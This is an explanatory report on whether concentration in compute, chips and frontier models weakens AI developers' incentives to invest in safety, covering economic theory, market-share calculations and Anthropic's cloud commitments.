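# Market concentration and the incentive to invest in AI safety

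## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Economists call such a market concentrated, and they disagree about how concentration affects safety, meaning the care these companies take to find and prevent harm from their models. One argument is that a company with few rivals can be careless without losing customers, because they have no better alternative. The opposing argument is that competition makes companies careless, because any company that stops to test falls behind, and that the world would be safer with fewer developers. Both arguments rest on ordinary economics, and a version of each appears in one early paper on the subject.

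A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It needs skilled staff, large datasets and *compute*, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train, study and run models. *Safety investment* means the money, staff and compute that a developer devotes to finding or reducing harm from its models, and the delay it accepts in doing so. Delay counts because *pre-deployment testing*, which checks a model for dangerous abilities and failures, can postpone its release. During two months of testing, a developer may lose far more in sales than it spends on salaries for the work.

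The claim that concentration weakens safety investment starts with compute and data. A few firms hold most of both, so newcomers struggle to build a comparable model. That gives the incumbents *market power*, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing most of their customers. Suppose an insurer has built its claims software on one developer's model, which makes the insurer a *downstream firm*, and the model starts to disclose other people's medical details. The insurer can complain and threaten to leave. But if no other model does the job, or if switching would mean rebuilding the software, the threat is empty, and the developer loses little by fixing the problem slowly.

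Rivals and outside evaluators also put less pressure on the developer. A developer with captive customers has less to fear from a competitor that advertises a safer model. *Third-party evaluators*, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices, usually cannot build a frontier model themselves and must rely on whatever access the developer grants. Faults that outsiders never find don't lead to lost sales or fines. Safety is therefore less profitable than it would be in a more open market, so a profit-seeking developer will spend less on it and test less before release.

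*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) formalises much of this chain. In the model, a vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can penalise the vendor only where someone has produced evidence. Monitoring is worthwhile for the customer only if evidence brings some recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave. The model divides that recourse by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the cost of switching supplier. A higher *s* therefore leads to less monitoring and less evidence, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty and so its spending on harm reduction. In the worked example, the system causes harm with probability 0.6 if the vendor does nothing to improve it. The vendor reduces that probability to 0.37 when *s* is 9 and to 0.27 when *s* is 1.

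Those numbers are illustrative (almost every other parameter equals 1), so only their direction matters. They concern lock-in, which is narrower than concentration. The model has one vendor throughout, so adding a rival can help only by lowering switching costs. Burnat and Davidson also call lock-in an amplifier. Even with moderate switching costs, a vendor may do too little if no independent party can collect the evidence.

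*External harm* falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, so the product's price does not reflect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone produce intimate images of another person without consent. Competition does not solve this problem, because even an insurer with ten suppliers to choose from has little commercial reason to press any of them over a cyberattack on somebody else. The captive-customer argument is therefore strongest for failures that hurt buyers and much weaker for catastrophic misuse, unless law or publicity makes harm to strangers costly for the developer.

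### How to measure concentration

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI: take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The index is 10,000 when a single firm has the whole market and near zero when many tiny firms share it. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight, so the leader in the example has 40 percent of sales but contributes more than half of the index.

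The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which sets out how the American competition authorities judge mergers, treats a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. Five equal firms exceed that threshold, at 2,000, while six fall below it, at 1,667. The authorities first used the threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and restored it in the 2023 guidelines. According to Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*, the next chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, kept those guidelines in effect. Being above the threshold is not an offence, but a merger that leaves a market above it and adds more than 100 points is presumed to harm competition, which the firms can try to rebut. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, they would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

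The example is invented, and where frontier AI falls on this scale depends heavily on whether one counts chips, cloud services, chatbots or models.

### One firm, a few firms, many firms

A concentration index of 3,000 does not measure how intensely the four firms compete. People on both sides of this debate cause a good deal of confusion by treating "competition" and "concentration" as opposites.

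A monopolist has market power and no rivals to race. It can hold back a model for six months of testing without losing customers, but it can also sell a sloppy product to people who have no alternative. Both arguments therefore apply fully to a monopoly and lead to opposite conclusions. In a market of many similar firms, no firm has market power, and buyers can leave a careless supplier if they can tell which suppliers are careless. But profits are thin, which leaves little to spend on testing.

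The claim about concentration concerns a middle case, in which a handful of firms may each have customers who cannot easily leave and still fear that a competitor will release the next big model first. *Racing* means giving up safety for speed to gain an advantage by releasing first, and four firms can race as intensely as forty.

Frontier developers can race each other and still have market power, so a developer that cuts its testing may be doing so because of the race, its market power, or both. People who want fewer developers often have in mind a move from four firms towards one, while people who want more competition often have in mind a move from four towards ten. Both could be right if safety investment is lowest somewhere in the middle.

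### Where the claim comes from

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, contains most of the argument. A foundation model is a large AI model that firms can adapt to many uses. Training one is very expensive but serving each additional user is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows, which gives the largest producer an advantage. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several.

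The claim rests on one of the consequences they listed. Consumers with less choice cannot easily move to a competitor, so companies have less incentive to invest in quality, for example in privacy safeguards. They noted that this reasoning assumes firms maximise profit, and in 2023 they were unsure whether the leading AI companies did.

Vipra and Korinek gave arguments both for and against concentration on safety grounds. In favour, they wrote that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research and develop dangerous capabilities faster, while a responsible monopolist would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. A small number of developers may also be easier to monitor. A concentrated producer may therefore be better at "internalising" safety risks, or treating them as its own costs. They also saw a possible benefit in the fact that a monopolist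 sells less than a competitive market would, because if each use of a model does some harm to outsiders, fewer uses do less harm.

They argued against concentration on the grounds that monopoly profits pay for bigger models sooner. A few rich firms can secure most of the chips and talent and build more capable systems faster than many poorer firms could, and those systems can go wrong in more ways. Concentration also strengthens regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

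The argument about captive customers is missing from that second list. Vipra and Korinek based their safety case against concentration on speed and lobbying. They discussed quality in a different part of the paper and connected it to safety only in the policy advice, where they wrote that concentration blunts market forces and that regulators must therefore ensure quality standards, including safety. They recommended keeping the market open to new entrants while holding the leading producers to high safety standards, much as governments do with public utilities. In a revision under the same title, Vipra and Korinek (2024) wrote of "a tendency towards concentration" where the earlier abstract had referred to natural monopoly, but they still wanted regulation to make developers bear the cost of safety risks.

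Campaigners against monopoly blame concentration far more readily. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (November 2023) argued that a handful of large technology companies had used their existing monopoly power to position themselves to control AI and to magnify many of the worst problems of the digital age. The clearest statement is in the *2025 Landscape Report* from the AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group. It says that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and that the public cannot meaningfully hold the industry to account without confronting that power. Myers West adds in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that the same few firms have shaped careers and prestige in AI research for over a decade. This matters for safety testing because many of the people qualified to criticise a model have built their careers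 in a field those firms influence.

These are arguments about accountability in general. Applying them to a developer's safety budget takes the further steps of the chain, some of which other writers supply. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* uses online platforms as the precedent. Competition narrowed, switching costs grew, and the companies left the public to bear privacy losses and harm to children. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supplies the step about outside testing. Firms have a reason to look for faults in their own models, because a model with known limits is easier to turn into a product. But they may ignore diffuse risks, such as a general loss of trust online, and academics who lack access to the models cannot test for those risks in their place. Konwinski raises the same worry in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing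 that "Safety is error correction" and that errors come to light when many capable people can look.

Some of the writing that blames concentration is really about racing, a particular kind of competition. In a section of *Beyond Monoliths* on the problem with concentrating AI, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) write that frontier companies face real incentives to "under-evaluate and under-report" risks because they are rushing to market in a contest that firms expect one winner to take. Several of them work for Martian, a company that promotes sending each query to whichever model suits it best, so they have a commercial interest in a market with many models. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that "a bit of market power" in AI might be a good thing, and point out that the industry is highly innovative with only a few players.

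### What the official reviews found

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, emphasizes competition most. It cites an estimate of 40 million dollars to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with a few cents to answer one query. With costs like these, a developer that gets ahead can capture a large market quickly, so it has a strong incentive to cut corners on testing if that would put it ahead. Elsewhere the review attributes concentration to nearly the same features: high fixed costs and a product that improves as more people use it. The cost structure that keeps the number of frontier developers small therefore also makes them hurry, and observers should expect to find concentration and haste together.

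Only one of the incentive problems in the review involves concentration. If hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on a company, the state may be unwilling to let it fail, and a company that counts on rescue may take larger risks. Economists know this problem well from other industries, though the review describes the empirical evidence on it as mixed. The review also notes that developers have a reason to be careful, because releasing a risky model may damage their reputation and lose them their users' trust.

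As of that review, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The review draws instead on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes cut back on safety procedures. It is more definite about outside testing, saying that developers typically have no strong incentive to give evaluators the time and access they need.

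A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both external harm and competitive pressure as market failures. A company that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and governments competing with each other may face the same trade-off. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. The review treats reliance on a small number of models as a separate coordination problem, because a single fault can spread to every application built on the same model. Neither review, in its discussion of incentives, argues that captive customers give a developer less reason to invest in safety.

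Theorists have begun to fill that gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model that supplies several competing downstream firms. In the model, competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not capture all the value its safety work creates for others. This is closer to the claim than anything in the two reviews, but it is a theoretical model, like Burnat and Davidson's, and neither can show what any developer has spent on safety.

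The claim therefore depends on three conditions, each of which could fail separately. First, frontier AI has to be concentrated enough, in compute, data or the models themselves, to give developers real market power. Second, that power has to lower a developer's return on safety by more than any easing of race pressure raises it. Third, developers have to act on the weaker incentive, with smaller safety budgets, shorter tests or looser commitments than they would otherwise have. The third condition could fail because a developer may spend heavily on safety if its founders believe in it or it fears regulation, even when its customers have little power to demand it.

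## How concentrated are compute, data and frontier models?

Whether frontier developers have market power depends on several markets, each supplying the next. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers use that capacity and data to train models, then use more capacity to answer customers' requests. One company dominates chips, and five own most of the data-centre capacity. Few companies make frontier models either, but the leading developer has changed since 2023.

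### Chips

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and the unit converts any other chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5 percent of the total for the five makers covered. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. From those shares,

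65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800.

That is more than two and a half times the American threshold of 1,800. The figure probably understates Nvidia's position, because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and most outsiders can only rent time on them there. Among the three makers that mostly sell to others (Nvidia, AMD and Huawei), the index is about 8,000.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite a higher figure, a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. That market excludes Google's and Amazon's chips, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that Nvidia lost a third of its business in two years. Korinek and Vipra add that several companies further up the supply chain, in manufacturing equipment and fabrication, are also near-monopolists.

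### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest operators of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes three quarters of Google's share to chips it designed itself.

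Google owns about 25 percent of AI compute, Meta about 10 percent, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together roughly 36 percent. If no other owner has more than about 5 percent, the HHI is between about 1,150 and 1,600, depending on how the 36 percent is split among those three companies. Ownership of AI compute is therefore less concentrated than chip-making, and its HHI is below the 1,800 threshold.

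A developer looking for capacity has fewer choices than this suggests, because much of the compute is not for rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps about half of its machine-learning capacity for itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the three largest AI clouds are almost certainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They compete with Oracle and with dozens of newer companies that specialise in AI. The largest of these newer companies is CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of active capacity by Epoch AI's count.

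### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so ownership figures are a poor guide to how much compute a frontier developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

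OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on which Nvidia chips it had probably added each year and how much power each kind needs. Chip makers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were operating and OpenAI had 11 percent of them. If it takes six months, OpenAI had 14 percent of about 12 million.

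Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) replaced the rough figures for the other developers with modelled estimates. The last column below shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
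| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the world total if installation takes three months and 51 percent if it takes six, so the share is likely, but not certain, to be under half. The OpenAI figure is the firmest, because a second method based on the company's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is weaker because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The Google and Meta figures are uncertain because it is unclear how each company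 divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

No single developer had a dominant share at that point. If the five developers were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. The rest of the world's compute, half or more of the total, probably went to smaller language-model developers, recommendation systems, open-weight models and AI for images, biology and robotics.

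These shares have probably risen since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. By comparison, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of all chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Spending and computing power are different measures, but chips also get cheaper per operation, so the computing power these companies buy grows even faster than their spending.

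In a simple projection by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects faster concentration, with the two companies controlling most usable AI compute by 2028, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both projections assume continued funding for this growth. Epoch AI doubts that anyone can fund it for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy, since spending on chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

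### Investors who are also suppliers

The layers are less separate than they have appeared so far. In a typical deal, a cloud company buys a stake in a developer, and the developer promises to spend a larger sum on that company's cloud over several years. The cloud company gets part of its investment back as revenue, and its stake gains value if the developer grows. In April 2026 Amazon committed up to 25 billion dollars to Anthropic on top of an earlier 8 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending more than 100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site inter.capital. Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar arrangement with Anthropic in November 2025. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments of up to 5 billion dollars from Microsoft and up to 10 billion from Nvidia, alongside Anthropic's 30-billion-dollar commitment to Microsoft's cloud. Google holds about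 14 percent of Anthropic and in April 2026 pledged up to 40 billion dollars more, most of it conditional on milestones, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, the inquiry found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic in effect tied capital to spending on the investor's own cloud. Smaller cloud companies may offer an equally good service at the same price and still lose the business, because they can't invest billions in their customers. OpenAI found Microsoft's terms so restrictive that it threatened antitrust action, and it has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

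Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, so it could favour them when it allocates its scarce chips. Jing, who holds shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, says no public evidence suggests that it has. She also describes a risk that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may compete less hard with Anthropic because it earns billions from renting compute to it.

If suppliers' stakes gave them control over developers, there would be fewer independent developers than it seems. Anthropic's suppliers don't appear to have that control, at least through votes. Its strategic partners mainly hold a class of stock without voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The suppliers' influence comes through contracts and capacity instead.

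### Anthropic's obligations

Anthropic had to describe those contracts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, calculated that $389.9 billion of this, or 82 percent, was committed to four firms that also develop AI models: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft.

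Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November listed purchase and lease commitments totalling 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to 900.9 billion dollars. About half of that, 451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and some obligations run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

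Some of that spending is more certain than the rest. Anthropic owes at least 121.3 billion dollars to Google, 110.0 billion to Amazon and 44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But 213.8 billion of the commitments depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with a right to terminate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. Those agreements are worth about 3.1 billion dollars a month at full delivery, and a termination could take effect in 2027 before replacement capacity is ready.

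In its October filing, Anthropic warns that it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce the risk, Anthropic spreads its work over four families of chips. It has also begun to lease capacity directly from data-centre operators, with 125.2 billion dollars of rent over five years. Even so, it spent only 482 million dollars on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

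A newcomer would probably get worse terms for compute than established developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's long-term contracts did not cover its needs, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. These purchases were the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. A start-up without a long record of revenue would have trouble signing the cheaper contracts.

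The commitments also bear on the rival argument about racing. Anthropic owes 70.7 billion dollars in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". If it delayed a new model for more tests, older models would keep earning money on the rented chips, but the company would risk the growth that is supposed to pay for them.

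### Frontier models

Revenue gives the best recent measure of concentration among developers, though an incomplete one. In August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). A full HHI would also need figures for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers. But the market is very probably highly concentrated by revenue, because for the HHI to be below 1,800, all other developers together would have to earn at least $75 billion a year, more than Anthropic does, and that revenue would have to be divided among many small firms.

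The split between Anthropic and OpenAI is less reliable than their combined size. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on other companies' clouds as revenue, whereas OpenAI has received nothing from sales of its models through Microsoft's cloud since April 2026. OpenAI's revenue therefore understates how widely its models are used.

High market shares have not protected the leader. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, including those Microsoft sold, and Google's accounted for 7 percent. By September 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and the market leader's model had only a 57 percent chance of beating the fifth-ranked model in a user's blind comparison. They also wrote that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Anthropic was too small to have its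 own entry in the 2023 figures but has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue.

The leading models are still close in ability. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Google is another strong competitor. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and are some months behind. A business that can accept that lag can run one on almost any cloud, which limits what the leaders can charge it. But a bank that wants the best available model for finding security holes has two or three suppliers.

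For now, most of Anthropic's customers have not signed long contracts with it, although it has signed long contracts with its own suppliers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Rewriting their software for another model may still cost them a good deal. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would tie them more closely.

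### What a newcomer can buy

Developers with enough money can get most kinds of training data. Public text is the easiest to get, since anyone can collect web pages, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away an archive of billions of them. Companies that gathered text before websites started blocking automated collection have some advantage, but nobody controls the supply of public text. Newspapers, publishers and online forums sell licences to their archives. A licence costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, so it is a greater burden for a small firm, and an exclusive licence would shut other developers out.

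Developers also pay doctors, lawyers, mathematicians and programmers to write difficult problems and good answers, and to grade models' output. This is expensive, but a newcomer with enough capital can hire the same people or use the same contractors.

Records of how people use a model are different because a newcomer can't buy them. Competitors have little reason to sell them and often have no right to, and a newcomer can't produce them until it has users of its own. The records show a developer where its model fails on real work, such as when a programmer rejects the model's code and explains why, or a user rephrases a question three times before getting a useful answer. OpenAI serves around a billion users who can generate such records. They would also reveal many safety faults, so a developer with a large user base may know about failures that nobody else can see.

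It is hard to say how large an advantage this gives. Developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail to calculate shares or an HHI. Business contracts commonly forbid a developer to train on what the customer sends, so a company that sells mostly to businesses has less user data to train on. A newcomer can also get some of the benefit by training its model on a stronger model's answers, although the leading developers prohibit this. xAI, which started in March 2023 with no chatbot users, had a model in the top three within 17 months, though it also had a close relationship with the social network X and an owner willing to spend enormous sums.

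A single training run needs less compute than the totals suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra compute had.

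An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 14 million chip-hours at full speed. Real training runs are well below full speed. At a third of full speed, the run would take 42 million chip-hours and cost about 84 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. That is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up, and it is less than one percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

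Most of the other 99 percent goes on serving customers and on experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI estimated that research and experiments, not final training runs, used most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By his figures, a newcomer could afford to repeat a known training method. Discovering the next one before Anthropic or OpenAI would cost far more, which fits a market where several companies follow a few months behind the leaders and very few overtake them.

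### Concentrated and contested layers

Chips are the most concentrated layer and the hardest to enter. Cloud capacity has several large owners, but a developer that needs a lot of it soon has only a few possible suppliers, most of which also compete with it. Few companies produce frontier models, and the leaders have high revenue shares, but they have changed places and their followers are close behind. Usage records are the only kind of data that clearly favours incumbents. Google is the only company with a strong position in every layer, since it designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, develops frontier models and holds part of Anthropic.

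Whether the model layer stays contested depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Neither is known yet, and *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios based on them. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they become like medicines after a patent expires ("Generic AI"). If they are interchangeable but expensive, a few very large producers sell them as a commodity, like crude oil ("Brent Crude AI"). If they are cheap to build but differ from one another, firms with special data lead in separate fields such as medicine or engineering ("Specialized Frontiers"). If they are expensive and different, each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and a few giants keep the profits ("Big AI").

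Gahntz expects chip and compute providers to do well in all four. Only Big AI would justify the current valuations of frontier developers.

The argument about captive customers is strongest in Big AI, and it could apply field by field in Specialized Frontiers. It mostly fails in Brent Crude AI, because customers can switch models even though only four or five companies make them, and those companies may race hard. The evidence from 2026 falls between Big AI and Brent Crude AI, because costs are very high and producers are few, but their models are close in ability. A financial crash could change that quickly. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened after the railroad boom, unless regulators act first.

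## Why would a developer with market power spend less on safety?

A profit-seeking developer spends money on safety when it expects to earn the money back. Market power could reduce that return because customers may be unable to leave over a fault, the price may not reflect what most of them would pay for a safer product, and other companies may receive part of the benefit. Customer lock-in is the most direct support for the claim that concentration reduces spending on safety. Under the economic theory of quality, market power could either raise or lower that spending, and in the most detailed model of the AI supply chain, a provider with more bargaining power spends more on safety.

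### Customers who cannot leave

Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, each of whom brings in 100,000 dollars of profit a year. Its model has a fault that occasionally leaks confidential text, and a fix would cost 5 million dollars. If a tenth of the customers would leave over the fault, the developer would lose 10 million dollars a year, so the fix pays for itself. If moving to another supplier costs so much that only 2 percent would leave, the loss is 2 million dollars and the developer leaves the fault in place, even though the leaks are just as harmful to customers.

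Concentration is only one reason customers may find it hard to leave a developer. Fewer suppliers means fewer good substitutes, but rewriting and retesting software can be expensive even in a market with twenty suppliers.

Ordinary chatbot users seem to move easily between assistants. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) survey of 170 active users, 82.4 percent used two or more AI assistants and 52.9 percent used three or more. The evidence on businesses is less clear. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 percent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that more firms were using several models, but most still concentrated their use on one, which looked more like experimentation than lasting reliance on several.

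These findings are compatible because a bank may have accounts with three suppliers and still run nearly all of its fraud checks on one model. The accounts make it easier to start the next project with another supplier, but they do little to make the fraud checks easier to move. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, likewise describes how switching can become difficult "both technically and behaviorally".

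Prices also suggest some lock-in. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, yet many customers still pay for the closed ones. Switching costs could explain this, but so could trust or abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

Customers do leave, though. Demirer and colleagues documented frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. By June, Anthropic was facing complaints, and Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

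That threat is about price, so the argument has a gap when applied to safety. A customer who can easily leave gives a developer reason to invest in safety only if the customer can tell which supplier is safer and cares enough to switch. A law firm will notice invented citations within a week, but it may never find out that the same model occasionally leaks confidential text. Lower switching costs could even lead customers to choose less carefully tested models if those are cheaper.

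Growth also weakens the lock-in argument for now. A developer expanding quickly has to win customers who are still free to choose, so it would lose sales after a public failure even if every existing customer were locked in. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists damage to enterprise trust among the ways a failure could hurt Anthropic's investors, along with legal liability, tighter regulation and slower deployments. Lock-in should do the most harm in a mature market, where most revenue comes from customers who signed up years ago. Frontier AI has not reached that point, although the multi-year contracts Anthropic has been offering would bring it closer.

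### What the marginal customer will pay

Even a captive customer may pay more for a better product, so a monopolist that makes its model safer can raise the price. This gives it a reason to invest that is missing from the lock-in argument. How strong that reason is depends on which customers limit the price.

Spence (1975) explains in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a firm that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough for its *marginal customer*, the one who only just finds the product worth buying. When quality improves, the firm can raise the price by what the improvement is worth to that customer. Other customers may value the improvement far more, but the firm can't learn this from prices.

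Suppose a developer has 100 customers and could add a safety feature for 500 dollars in total. The feature is worth 2 dollars to the marginal customer and 10 dollars to the average one. If the developer adds it, it can raise its price by only 2 dollars without losing customers, which brings in 200 dollars. It therefore doesn't add the feature, even though the feature is worth 1,000 dollars to its customers in total.

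For a small improvement, the developer would gain almost nothing by instead raising the price by 6 dollars and losing a few customers. A monopolist has already set its price at the point where the extra revenue from charging slightly more equals the profit lost on customers who leave.

Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018), in *Quality overprovision in cable television markets*, set out the general conditions. Let P(s, q) be the price at which the firm can sell s units of quality q, and let c(q) be the cost of making one unit. The monopolist raises quality until

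∂P(s, q)/∂q = c′(q),

so that the last improvement adds as much to the marginal customer's willingness to pay as it adds to the cost of a unit. A planner who counted every customer's benefit would raise quality until

(1/s) ∫₀ˢ ∂P(x, q)/∂q dx = c′(q),

where the left side is the average value of the improvement over all s customers. In the example, the feature costs 5 dollars per customer. The firm compares that with 2 dollars, and the planner compares it with 10.

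A developer with market power can also spend too much on safety, at least by its customers' own valuation. If the feature were worth 10 dollars to the marginal customer and 2 dollars on average, the developer would earn 1,000 dollars from it and would be willing to spend 500 dollars on something worth only 200 dollars to its customers.

The marginal customer for a frontier model might be a hobbyist who barely finds the subscription worthwhile and has no secrets to leak, but it might equally be a hospital that cares about leaks more than almost any other customer and would buy if it trusted the model with patient records. A developer trying to win cautious businesses has a strong reason to fix the faults that put them off. Adding a rival also changes which customers are marginal, because the developer must then worry about customers choosing between two suppliers as well as those deciding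 whether to buy at all.

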